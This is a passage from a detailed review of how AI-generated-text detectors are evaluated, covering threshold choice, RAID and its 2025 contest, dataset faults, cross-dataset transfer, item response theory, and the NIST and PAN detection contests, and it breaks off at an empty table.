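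AUROC helps to show why a detector's FPR misses its target. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested RoBERTa classifiers on texts unlike their training data. One had an AUROC of 0.995, so its scores separated human from AI text well and only the default threshold was wrong. Another had a high FPR and an AUROC of 0.806, and no new threshold could fully fix it. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster posts on social media, was designed to distinguish poor thresholds from poor scores. It tests detectors at their default thresholds, where legitimate ones exist, and at thresholds set on a separate collection of 6,000 texts. It does not apply Binoculars' published threshold to versions of Binoculars built on other language models.

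Moving a threshold to reduce false positives can make a detector miss much more AI text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* found that a classifier using the default threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged 9.5% of human passages in Kazakh. A threshold set on unseen human passages cut this to 1.3%, but detection of texts from one Kazakh model fell from 77.8% to 33.3%. Results can also depend on chance in training. Across three training runs of one version of the classifier, which differed only in their random starting point, the true positive rate at the new threshold ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%.

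Evaluators can instead set the threshold on the test texts. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of the benchmark's human texts. All detectors that can reach this FPR are then compared at the same rate, and a poor default threshold doesn't lower any detector's score. With 14,971 human texts, about 750 are false positives, so chance has little effect on the result. But because the threshold is chosen to produce a 5% FPR on these texts, the test can't reveal a detector whose FPR would jump to 30% on new ones.

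Another common rule, Youden's index, picks the threshold with the largest J = TPR − FPR, and so treats a false accusation and a miss as equally serious. Suppose a detector catches 74% of machine texts at an FPR of 1% and 90% at an FPR of 10%. J is 0.73 at the first threshold and 0.80 at the second, so the rule picks the second, which produces ten times as many false accusations. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) applies the index to texts kept separate from the test set, which avoids tuning on the test data, but notes that the index doesn't target any particular error rate. The index suits studies of how well scores separate two classes, but it is a poor way to set thresholds for schools.

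Thresholds chosen using the test texts are useful for diagnosis if evaluators label them as diagnostic. *NormDetect* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 21 of 7,521 human texts, 2.8 times the rate set in calibration. To test whether this explained Fast-DetectGPT's strong detection rate, *NormDetect* lowered the threshold of its own detector until that detector also wrongly flagged 21 human texts. The two detectors then caught 61.2% and 60.3% of machine texts, a difference that could be due to chance. *NormDetect* states that neither detector would use this threshold in practice.

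The third approach is to set a new threshold for each condition. There is a good case for doing this with text length, because users can count the words in a text before they check it and choose the threshold to match. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) first set thresholds at a target FPR of 5% on texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). At those thresholds, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human texts, while log-likelihood flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average FPR back to 5.0% for every detector and length.

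Refitting the threshold for each attack is much harder to defend. *Attacking Only Half the Data* criticises Wu and colleagues for doing this in DetectRL, where they used Youden's index to choose thresholds on the same texts they used for evaluation. If an attack makes both human and machine texts look more machine-like, the refitted threshold moves up and hides the rise in false accusations. Users can't refit the threshold this way because they don't know whether someone has altered a text. A separate threshold is therefore reasonable for conditions that users can observe, such as length, language or genre, but not for the attack or the generator.

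Setting a separate threshold for each condition requires enough human texts in each one. Under their rule of 25 expected false positives, Rajendhran and colleagues could set a single threshold for an FPR as low as about 0.03%, but separate thresholds for each format only for FPRs of 0.25% or higher. It may not be worth setting a threshold for some conditions. *How Short Is Too Short?* found that none of its three detectors caught 80% of machine texts at any length from 10 to 200 tokens, even with a threshold for each length. It proposes that a detector should abstain on lengths where it can't reach a minimum detection rate.

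## Shared benchmarks with fixed sets of texts

The projects in this section publish their test texts so that every developer can use the same ones, whereas MGTEVAL lets each user choose the texts.

### From HC3 to RAID

HC3, a 2023 collection, pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions and became a standard test for ChatGPT detectors. But a detector that does well on HC3 may have learned only patterns specific to ChatGPT's writing. Later collections added more models and languages, as well as attacks meant to evade detection.

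| Benchmark | Year | Size | Generators | Attacks | Decoding settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 2023 | 26,900 | ChatGPT only | No | No |
| MGTBench | 2023 | 2,817 | Several | Yes | No |
| M4 | 2023 | 122,000 | Several, in several languages | No | No |
| MAGE | 2023 | 447,000 | 27 models | No | No |
| DetectRL | 2024 | About 235,000 | Four models | Yes | No |
| RAID | 2024 | 6.2 million | 11 models | Yes | Yes |

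Dugan and colleagues compared RAID with 12 earlier collections. Only two included attacks, none varied the decoding settings, and some lacked information about the settings used. Dugan and colleagues argue that such easy tests are one reason developers could report inflated accuracy.

### How RAID works

RAID starts from 14,971 human texts of eight types: abstracts of scientific papers, plot summaries of books, BBC news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and introductions to Wikipedia articles. It has nearly 2,000 texts of each type except film reviews, of which it has 1,143. All the abstracts come from papers dated 2023 or later, because Dugan and colleagues wanted to rule out that the models had memorised them.

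For each human text, all 11 models received the title and a request to write a text of the same type. Each human text has 34 machine counterparts, one for every pairing of model and decoding setting, which makes 509,014 machine texts in all. The benchmark also includes a copy of every text, human and machine, altered by each of 11 attacks. With the unaltered originals, that makes 12 versions of 523,985 texts, or 6,287,820 texts in total.

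Each machine text shares its title with a human text, so a detector can't succeed by recognising topics. Length may still help it, since the prompts did not specify one. Human texts average 379 tokens, while GPT-3's average 186.

Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors on these texts: four trained classifiers, four statistical methods and four commercial products (GPTZero, Originality, Winston and ZeroGPT). They did not train any of them on RAID and kept the default settings, to test how detectors handle unfamiliar text. They define accuracy as the detection rate at a false positive rate of 5% on RAID's own human texts.

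### Which conditions broke which detectors

The table shows six of the 12 detectors. The first five columns of figures are for unattacked text and the last three are for attacked text from all 11 models.

| Detection rate at 5% FPR | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MPT, base version | All models | Look-alike letters | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 58.1% | 85.0% | 9.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
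| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 45.2% | 79.6% | 37.7% | 43.5% | 80.3% |
| RADAR | 64.7% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 70.9% | 59.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 24.8% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| GLTR | 66.6% | 81.4% | 53.7% | 35.4% | 62.6% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 72.9% |

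Originality has the highest rate on unattacked text and the lowest under look-alike letters, while GPTZero's rate hardly changes under that attack. Replacing words with synonyms lowers the rates of Binoculars and GLTR, which work from word probabilities, but raises Originality's. The average for all models would tell a buyer little about how a detector performs under a particular attack.

A detector's average score on RAID, and therefore its rank, depends on how many texts the benchmark contains from each model. The six open models supply 24 of every 34 machine texts, because Dugan and colleagues ran them under more decoding settings than the five closed ones. Originality leads Binoculars by 85.0% to 79.6% overall, but averaged over the five closed models alone, Binoculars leads by 96.2% to 91.2%. GPTZero ranks sixth of the 12 detectors overall but second on GPT-4, behind Winston.

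Some averages also hide complete or nearly complete failures. On news articles, Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text generated with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of the texts that the base version of Mistral generated with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Similar changes of model and settings reduced Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 100% to 0% and Originality's from 100% to 14%. The penalty makes text less predictable, and so harder for probability-based detectors to tell from human writing.

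Dugan and colleagues also found that detectors do best on the kinds of text they trained on. The clearest examples are the RoBERTa classifiers trained on GPT-2 text, one of which caught at least 95% of GPT-2 texts in each of five types of writing, but seldom more than 60% of the texts from other models. RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles and 0.4% of its film reviews. Dugan and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data, though they can only infer from the results what the commercial detectors trained on.

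*Attacking Only Half the Data*, a re-analysis of RAID, supports these benchmarks' emphasis on generators. It scored nine detectors on texts from 22 combinations of model and decoding setting, all without a repetition penalty. For eight of the nine, the choice of generator changed AUROC more than any attack did. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but had an AUROC of 0.430 on texts from MPT with random sampling. The most damaging attack on it, synonym substitution, lowered its AUROC by only 0.181.

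The 5% limit on the false positive rate is also higher than many users would accept. In this test, no threshold brought the rate below 0.88% for Fast-DetectGPT or 0.62% for Originality, so neither could run at 0.5%. Dugan and colleagues concluded that detectors were not ready for high-stakes use, and oppose using them to discipline anyone.

### The leaderboard

RAID has a public leaderboard. According to Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Dugan hopes it will do for detection what leaderboards did for computer vision.

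Dugan and colleagues publish about a tenth of RAID without labels, as a test set. Developers run their detectors on these texts and submit the scores through the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A program compares the scores with the hidden labels, and the detector appears on the leaderboard once a maintainer approves the entry. The standard FPR is 5%. Detectors that trained on RAID are listed separately from those that did not, because only the latter's results show how a detector handles unfamiliar text.

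This arrangement relies on the entrants' honesty in two ways. Developers declare whether they trained on RAID, and they run their own detectors, so the organisers see only the scores. Because the human texts come from public collections, a dishonest entrant could look them up and give them low scores and everything else high scores, without using a detector.

The collection has grown since 2024, and Dugan and colleagues now describe it as having over 10 million texts, including Czech news, German news and Python code. The additions come with labels and are not part of the leaderboard's test set, which still covers the original eight types of English text. The list of 11 models has not changed, and none of them was released after autumn 2023.

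RAID is hard to update because some of its generators no longer exist in the same form, so nobody can produce new texts that match the old ones. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 in January 2024, and Cohere does not number the versions of its model. If the organisers replaced the old texts with texts from newer models, they would have to run every listed detector again. The leaderboard therefore gives a fair comparison on text from 2023, and a buyer has to judge how well the results apply to text written today.

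### The 2025 contest on RAID

The 2024 tests used detectors that had not been trained on RAID. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that instead tested how well one detector can do when its developers know every model, type of text and attack in advance.

Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. They had the labelled part of RAID for training, links to the collections that the human texts came from, and the code for the attacks. The test documents were new, but they covered the same eight types of text, the same 11 models and the same 11 attacks. The measure was again the detection rate at an FPR of 5%, with a separate threshold for each type of text.

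| System | Trained on RAID | Detection rate, no attacks | Lowest and highest by type of text | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos, version 1.0.3 | Yes | 99.4% | 98.3% to 100% | 97.2% |
| Pangram | Yes | 99.3% | 98.5% to 99.9% | 97.7% |
| USTC-BUPT, RoBERTa-Large | Yes | 98.1% | 96.1% to 99.9% | 92.7% |
| Binoculars (organisers' baseline) | No | 79.0% | 76.0% to 82.8% | 71.3% |
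| MOSAIC-4 | No | 75.2% | 63.7% to 81.4% | 69.3% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS, L3-60 | No | 57.1% | 36.5% to 68.9% | 51.4% |

Five of the 23 detectors caught more than 99% of machine texts when no attacks were applied. Four came from Leidos, an American technology contractor, and one from Pangram. The worst entry caught 3.2%, less than it would have caught by flagging 5% of texts at random.

Entrants coped well with attacks that they could reverse by cleaning the text, such as inserted paragraph breaks. The hardest attacks were replacing letters with look-alikes, paraphrasing and swapping in synonyms. The average detector caught only 49.2% of texts with look-alike letters, although entrants had the code that made the substitutions. The best systems still had detection rates above 90% under each of these three attacks, so performance depended mostly on how well teams had prepared.

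The contest shows that a single detector can learn to recognize the output of 11 generators across eight types of text, which was not obvious beforehand. The detector does not have to be large, because Leidos used a compressed version of RoBERTa.

The contest provides very little evidence of how detectors perform on unseen generators, because none of the test texts came from one. Pangram first trained its detector on many datasets, languages and models, then added the RAID examples that the detector had got most wrong. Leidos trained small classifiers for the contest. Their results on RAID are nearly identical, but the two detectors could perform very differently on text from a new model. The gap between 99% and Binoculars' 79% also does not measure how good the two methods are in general, since Binoculars had no training on these generators.

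Dugan and colleagues say that strong results in this setting do not imply success on unseen models. They defend the setting as realistic because most text that detectors are given will come from a few popular models, likely Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. None of those three is in RAID, so the defence works only for developers who keep retraining their detectors as people move to new models, and a fixed benchmark can't show whether they do.

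The 99% figures also depend on few human texts. The test set has 200 human texts of each type, so each threshold is set where ten of them are flagged. By chance, a detector's true FPR on new texts of the same type could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. At an FPR of 0.5%, each threshold would depend on a single text.

### Faults in the data

A detector can also score well because the benchmark's human and machine texts differ in some irrelevant way. Gritsai and colleagues surveyed the quality of detection datasets and found such differences in many of them. Dugan and colleagues, who cite this survey, checked RAID for the same problem and found it there too.

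In RAID, every generated recipe has its steps in a numbered list, and no human recipe does. The human abstracts have line breaks at regular intervals, which the generated ones lack. A detector could score well on recipes just by learning to spot numbered lists. To estimate the effect, Dugan and colleagues removed the worst examples by hand and trained one RoBERTa classifier on the original data and one on the cleaned data. The score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They call the drop small but significant, and say they can't yet tell whether such giveaways explain the contest's high scores.

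Individual entries suggest that some detectors did rely on formatting. A second detector from USTC-BUPT caught 98.8% of generated recipes and 83.1% of generated abstracts, the two types with known formatting differences, but only 40.5% of Reddit posts and between 3% and 8% of the other five types. Three detectors from another team caught 88% to 94% of recipes and no more than 57.1% of any other type. However, recipes may also be easy to detect because they are so formulaic.

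The giveaways are unlikely to explain all of the detectors' success. The Leidos and Pangram detectors also caught more than 98% of the AI-written news articles, poems and book summaries, where nobody has reported a similar fault. But the organisers inspected the data by hand, so they may have missed less visible differences.

DetectRL mislabels some machine text as human. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found machine text in 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human in one of the benchmark's prepared evaluation sets, and in 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. The paper's main text describes the reverse error, human text labelled machine, but these counts come from its detailed account. The paper confirmed the fault by matching the records to the original collection and comparing their three-character sequences. The original collection has the right labels, so the mistake happened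 when the prepared sets were assembled.

An error of this size would make most measurements unreliable. A perfect detector gives every machine text a higher score than every human text, but if a third of the texts labelled human are machine texts like the others, its AUROC is only 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83. Its detection rate at an FPR of 1% would be about 3%, because the threshold would have to be high enough to classify nearly all of the mislabelled texts as human. Wu and colleagues reported AUROCs as high as 0.97 for DetectRL, which suggests that those figures came from sets without the fault. Anyone who trained or tested a detector on the two faulty sets should repeat the work.

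Some of DetectRL's machine texts can also be identified because they open with a chatbot's introduction to its answer, which human texts never do. Most of these texts come from one generator.

These faults affect the fourth premise of the argument for shared tests, that any large gap between detectors on the same texts comes from the detectors. This is still true when the texts are faulty, but the gap may show which detector is better at spotting numbered lists. Unlike a vendor's private test set, a shared benchmark is examined by many people, who can correct it for everyone.

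### Transfer to other models and text types

*Detecting the Machine*, a March 2026 study by Baidya and colleagues, tested what happens when a detector is applied to a different collection of texts. The study used two sets of answers to questions, HC3 and ELI5. The machine answers in HC3 came from ChatGPT, and those in ELI5, which is named after a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, came from Mistral-7B. The researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length, so that a detector could not succeed by counting words.

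Each detector was trained on one set and tested on both. The table gives the AUROCs for five detectors. The last three detectors are a small neural network that reads sequences of two to five words, a classifier that uses more than 60 measures of style, and another that uses 22 simpler measures.

| Detector | HC3, tested on HC3 | HC3, tested on ELI5 | ELI5, tested on ELI5 | ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
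| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Small neural network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Style classifier (over 60 measures) | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest (22 measures) | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

In tests within a single collection, four of the five detectors are nearly perfect on HC3, so those scores give a buyer no reason to prefer one of the four. The differences appear only on the other collection, where RoBERTa does far better than the small neural network. Baidya and colleagues say that every family of detectors lost between 5 and 30 points of AUROC, but in their own results RoBERTa lost only 2.5 and 3.4 points.

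RoBERTa could still be unsafe to use despite its small loss of AUROC. When it was trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, its accuracy at the default threshold was 79.7%. It caught almost every machine text, so nearly all its errors were on human answers, and it must have flagged about 40% of them. DeBERTa flagged about 85%. A user with new human texts could set a new threshold and recover much of RoBERTa's performance, but the published HC3 result would not show that this was necessary.

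The comparison changes both the generator and the human texts, so it can't show which matters more. The human texts may differ less than the names suggest, because about 69% of the HC3 questions also come from the same Reddit forum.

Baidya and colleagues therefore ran a second test with five small open models whose texts were not in the detectors' training data. Each model answered questions from both HC3 and ELI5. Detectors trained on HC3 mostly worked well on the new models' answers when the questions also came from HC3, with RoBERTa's AUROC staying between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, its AUROC was 0.858 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and catching 95% of that model's answers would have meant flagging 41% of human answers.

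They conclude that a change in the type of text harms detection more than a change of model, and cite DeBERTa, whose AUROC on ELI5 questions was between 0.499 and 0.607 for all five new models. But the same detector had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 answers from Mistral-7B, so the type of text can't fully explain the low AUROCs. DeBERTa gave most ELI5 texts, human or machine, a score close to 1, so small differences between these scores may have determined the AUROC.

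Baidya and colleagues tried to predict which new generators would be hard to detect by measuring how far each model's texts lay from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representation. Contrary to their expectation, more distant models tended to be easier to detect, though the relationship was weak. The two Qwen2.5 models were closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in detection performance. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so distance from ChatGPT is not a dependable predictor. For now, detectors need to be tested on each new generator.

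The study covers only short English answers, and none of its new models has more than 13 billion parameters. Like RAID, it shows that a detector's results carry over to some unseen generators but not others, and that a high score on familiar text doesn't predict which.

### Measuring the texts as well as the detectors

Benchmarks usually count every text equally, whether all detectors classify it correctly or none do. Item response theory, developed for educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, because a pupil who answers ten hard questions correctly has shown more than one who answers ten easy ones. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to detection, treating texts as the questions and detectors as the pupils.

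In its simplest form, the model says that detector l classifies text i correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−αᵢ(θₗ − βᵢ)))

Here θₗ is the detector's ability, βᵢ is the text's difficulty and αᵢ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the text separates strong detectors from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. Suppose one detector's ability is 1 above a text's difficulty and another's is 1 below. If α is 2, they succeed with probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the text separates them well. If α is 0.5, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, and the text gives much weaker evidence of which is better.

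Detectors rely on different signals, so a single ability score may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues give each detector five abilities (θ) and each text five difficulties (β) and five discriminations (α). The exponent becomes a sum over the five dimensions, Σₖ αᵢₖ(θₗₖ − βᵢₖ), so strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. They tried 2 to 15 dimensions and chose five because that model predicted held-out answers well and was still simple enough to interpret.

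The difficulties in this version are only relative, because different sets of five can give exactly the same probabilities. Each text also has ten parameters but only 14 right-or-wrong answers from which to estimate them, so the estimates must depend heavily on the statistical assumptions that Zhao and colleagues make about typical values.

#### The texts and the rankings

Their benchmark has 32,000 texts. Half are human: 4,000 each of scientific abstracts, short stories, news articles and Yelp reviews, all written before ChatGPT's release. For the other half, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B each continued 4,000 human texts from their first 30 words. These generators are much newer than RAID's. PAN's six-class scheme would count the continuations as mixed, because a person began each text.

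Most of the 14 detectors, which were 11 statistical methods and three RoBERTa classifiers, did poorly. The table gives the AUROC of seven of them on all the texts and on two of the four text types, with each detector's rank among the 14 in brackets.

| Detector | All texts | Abstracts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 (1) | 0.722 (8) | 0.583 (3) |
| Likelihood | 0.642 (2) | 0.816 (3) | 0.588 (2) |
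| LogRank | 0.621 (4) | 0.809 (4) | 0.552 (6) |
| Rank | 0.614 (5) | 0.876 (1) | 0.511 (10) |
| NPR | 0.604 (6) | 0.863 (2) | 0.496 (11) |
| Binoculars | 0.590 (9) | 0.661 (11) | 0.523 (8) |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 (14) | 0.335 (14) | 0.465 (13) |

The Rank method is the best of the 14 on abstracts but performs close to chance on reviews. DetectGPT is the best overall and on stories, but eighth on abstracts. A benchmark with more abstracts would therefore have had a different winner, and so would RAID if it had included fewer texts from open models.

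The choice of measure matters as well. RoBERTa-Large had the highest F1 on news and reviews, at 0.666 and 0.669, because it flagged almost every text. Flagging every text gives almost the same F1, and RoBERTa-Large's accuracy was close to 50% on both types.

#### What the estimated abilities mean

Every detector has its highest estimate on the same one of the five dimensions, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a general ability. Estimates on this dimension correlate strongly with F1 (0.87). Fast-DetectGPT ranks first with 2.00, and DetectGPT ranks last with 0.49, although DetectGPT had the best AUROC and the third-best accuracy.

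The thresholds may explain this. Zhao and colleagues set each detector's threshold with Youden's index on the test texts. We can calculate from accuracy and F1 that Fast-DetectGPT caught about 86% of machine texts and wrongly flagged about 64% of human ones, while DetectGPT caught about 63% and wrongly flagged about 38%. The "general ability" may therefore partly measure how readily a detector flags text, but it can't measure only that, since RoBERTa-Large flagged nearly everything and has a middling estimate of 1.23.

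The same doubt applies to the estimates for the texts. Zhao and colleagues found that the human or machine label explained far more of the variation in difficulty and discrimination than text type or length did. If most detectors flag most texts, machine texts will look easy and human texts hard, regardless of their content. No user would choose thresholds that flag between a third and nearly all human texts, so a text's difficulty at those thresholds may differ from its difficulty in practice. Zhao and colleagues list their reliance on yes-or-no answers as a limitation. It would be useful to run the same model on answers at an FPR of 1%.

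On a second dimension, which is easier to interpret, the statistical methods mostly have positive estimates and the three RoBERTa classifiers have negative ones. This suggests that the two families succeed on different texts, which fits the RAID results, where replacing words with synonyms hurt statistical detectors and helped the classifier trained on GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues fitted the model separately to each type of text and found a different pattern of abilities each time.

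#### A smaller benchmark

Running 14 detectors on 32,000 texts is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would give similar results. They sorted the texts into 12 groups with similar difficulty and discrimination, and kept the 174 texts closest to the centre of each group. This subset has 2,088 texts, 6.5% of the total, with 1,243 human texts and 845 machine texts from all four types. Detectors that did well on the full benchmark also tended to do well on the subset, although several were more accurate there, probably because it contains only the most typical texts of each group.

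A compact benchmark would be valuable, especially for commercial detectors that charge by the word. But a random sample of 2,088 texts would already estimate each detector's accuracy to within about two percentage points, without pushing the estimate upwards. The subset has to do better than that to justify the method, because finding it required running all 14 detectors on all 32,000 texts. The model may be more useful for diagnosing problems in a benchmark, such as texts that don't help distinguish between detectors, or types of text on which the machine half covers a much narrower range than the human half. Zhao and colleagues found the second problem in their scientific abstracts.

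The choice of detectors limits all these results. The statistical methods that compute word probabilities with a language model used GPT-Neo-2.7B, which dates from 2021. Their low scores may be due to that old model, the much newer generators, or both. The study did not test commercial detectors, attacks or different decoding settings, the conditions that changed the rankings most on RAID. Zhao and colleagues also checked the subset only against the 14 detectors they had used to choose it, so it may not rank a new detector correctly.

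## Contests between generators and detectors

A fixed benchmark becomes dated, and developers can train on whatever its organisers have published. Some organisers therefore run contests in which generator teams produce machine texts meant to pass as human, and detector teams try to tell these from human texts without seeing the labels. NIST ran one such contest, the GenAI pilot, in 2024 and 2025. PAN runs another every year with ELOQUENT, a lab that organises tests of language models.

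The organisers score every detector on every generator's texts, which gives a grid of AUROCs with a row for each detector and a column for each generator. The average of a row rates a detector and the average of a column rates a generator, but both depend on who else entered. If a team enters a poor detector, every generator's average improves although no text has changed. RAID scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared because they come from the same texts, but contest scores from different years come from different texts and different opponents.

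### The NIST pilot

NIST launched its pilot in April 2024 and closed the last round in January 2025. Generator teams received topics with about 25 newswire articles each, and their software had to summarise each topic in at most 250 words. Four people also summarised each topic to supply the human texts. Detector teams received the summaries without the articles and scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

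Generator and detector teams took turns. In the detectors' first round, all the machine summaries came from NIST's baseline generators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. NIST included the generator teams' first summaries in the second round and their next summaries in the third. It also chose two older detectors, RADAR and an OpenAI classifier from the GPT-2 era, as baselines, and showed generator teams how a baseline detector did on their summaries.

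Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, summarize each grid by the share of pairings that the detector won. A detector wins if its AUROC against a generator is above 0.5 and its mean squared error on that generator's summaries (BrierT) is below 0.25. The table gives these win rates and the size of each round. An entry is one set of scores, and a team could submit many.

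| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 64 | 160 | 288 |
| Summaries from generator teams | 0 | 270 | 1,215 |
| Detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Entries from those teams | 50 | 137 | 160 |
| Entries from the three busiest teams | 30 | 126 | 150 |
| Pairings won by detectors | 52% | 56% | 76% |

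Participation was low and fell quickly. There were 172 registrants, but only six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and four teams competed in both roles. Three of the six generator teams returned for their second round, and one company supplied more than half of all generator entries.

The detectors' win rate rose from 52% to 76%. Iyer and colleagues also found more AUROCs close to 1 in each round, and take this as a sign that detectors improved, although the test sets differed. The pooled figures are weak evidence of improvement. In the last round, one team supplied 92 of the 160 entries, so the win rate mostly reflects a few teams' many attempts. Each test set also included the previous set's texts, and NIST's site showed teams an entry's score soon after they uploaded it. A team with many entries could therefore tune its detector to the test texts without seeing the labels.

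A better sign of progress comes from a company that entered one detector per round. On GPT-4's summaries, its detector's AUROC rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the last, though the last round covered more topics. In that round the detector also had near-perfect results against 25 entries from generator teams.

The rule for winning is also lenient, because it leaves out the scores a detector gives to human texts. A detector that scored every human summary 0.90 and every machine summary 0.91 would win all its pairings with an AUROC of 1, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it would label every human summary as machine-written.

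#### One detector, two opposite results

The grid shows failures that an average would hide. One detector in the last round had an AUROC of 0.9972 against seven generator entries and 0.4972 against four others. We can infer from these figures and its Brier scores that it answered only 0 or 1 and wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries. Its AUROC would then be (179 + ½)/180 = 0.9972 if it flagged every summary from a generator, and (179 × ½)/180 = 0.4972 if it flagged none. It therefore caught everything from seven entries and nothing from four, with the same false positive rate (FPR) of 0.6%. Two of the four it missed came from the company that had submitted all seven it caught.

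Another pairing had an AUROC of 0.0083, so nearly all the machine summaries got lower scores than the human ones. Under the pilot's rules this was a clear win for the generator, even though reversing the detector's scores would have separated the machine summaries from the human ones almost perfectly.

#### Limitations

Iyer and colleagues list several limits of the pilot. It covered only summaries and assumed that each text was wholly human or wholly machine-written. Some detectors may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the human summaries instead of general signs of human writing. The evaluation also took a lot of labour and computing, which makes it hard to scale up.

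Lee and Iyer add that the results don't necessarily apply to real use and are descriptive statistics without estimates of uncertainty. Some entries did not look like real attempts, and one gave every summary a score of 1, although NIST's software included a check for identical scores. Such an entry has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and so loses every pairing, which lowers the detectors' win rate. Lee and Iyer say that these entries must be removed before anyone draws inferences.

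The pilot also provides little evidence about the quality of the evasive summaries. Iyer and colleagues describe nine kinds of quality measure that compare a summary with its source articles or with human summaries, but they report only AUROC and Brier scores. A generator could do well on these with a summary that no analyst would want to read. They identify teams by codes and don't name the models behind the entrants' summaries, so a buyer can't learn which models the best detectors recognised.

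### NIST's 2026 Text Challenge

In its evaluation plan for the next contest, NIST (2026) adds a third role, "prompters", who write the instructions for the text-writing systems that generator teams submit. For each topic, a prompter writes one prompt for an accurate narrative and one for a misleading narrative that ordinary readers would still believe. According to the challenge's web page, *GenAI*, the misleading texts can later help train detectors to recognise such narratives.

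Detector teams return two scores for each text: one for whether a machine wrote it, and a believability score that predicts the share of the public that would believe its main message. NIST plans to check these predictions against human readers, who rate their belief on a five-step scale from "I strongly disbelieve it" to "I strongly believe it". The detector gets no source article to check the facts against, so the believability score measures how convincing a text seems, not whether it is true.

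Separating the model from the prompt could show which of the two fooled a detector, which the pilot could not do. But the plan has each generator team register with a prompter and submit its own prompts. Unless NIST also runs one team's prompts on another team's model, the effects of model and prompt will stay mixed.

The plan does fix some of the pilot's weaknesses. Teams submit self-contained software, which NIST runs on hidden texts on its own servers. NIST will also limit entries per team, which makes it harder to tune a detector by trial and error. Systems normally run without internet access, but approved ones may call commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through a connection that NIST provides. That could bring in newer models, whose absence Lee and Iyer regretted after the pilot.

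NIST's two descriptions of the challenge disagree about what counts as success:

| | Evaluation plan, February 2026 | Web page, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator succeeds if | AUROC is close to 0.5 | AUROC is 0.5 or lower |
| Detector's believability scores succeed if | They are low for misleading texts | They match the share of people who believe the text |

The plan's rule for generators is better than the web page's because it would not reward the pilot's AUROC of 0.0083, but its rule for believability is worse. If a false story is written so well that 80% of readers believe it, a detector that correctly predicts 0.8 does well under the web page's rule and badly under the plan's. NIST said it would finalise the plan after discussions with registrants, so it may settle both points then.

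The challenge is behind schedule. The February plan scheduled the two test phases between late July and the end of October 2026. By late June, NIST had moved the discussion with registrants from April to July and the trial run from May and June to September and October. It listed the dates of both test phases as "TBD".

### PAN and ELOQUENT

PAN and ELOQUENT have run their yearly contest, called "Voight-Kampff" after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, since 2024. ELOQUENT's teams write texts meant to evade detection, and PAN's teams build the detectors.

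The 2024 contest used pairs of one human and one machine text, the easiest of PAN's seven difficulty levels. About 30 systems took part. Most of the changes meant to evade detection had little effect, except cutting the texts very short. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, every dataset from ELOQUENT's teams fooled some detectors some of the time, but none consistently fooled the better ones.

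#### The 2025 detectors

For 2025, PAN's organisers gave detectors one text at a time, added newer models such as GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and held back texts from OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini for the test. They scored each detector on 11 subsets of the test texts and averaged the results. Only one subset, with 285 of the 3,801 machine texts, came from ELOQUENT's teams. The organisers had made nearly all the rest, so the contest was closer to a hidden benchmark than NIST's was.

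Twenty-four teams submitted detectors. The ranking used the mean of AUROC, the complement of the Brier score, C@1, F1 and F0.5u. The error rates in the last two columns below did not affect the ranking.

| System | Mean score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
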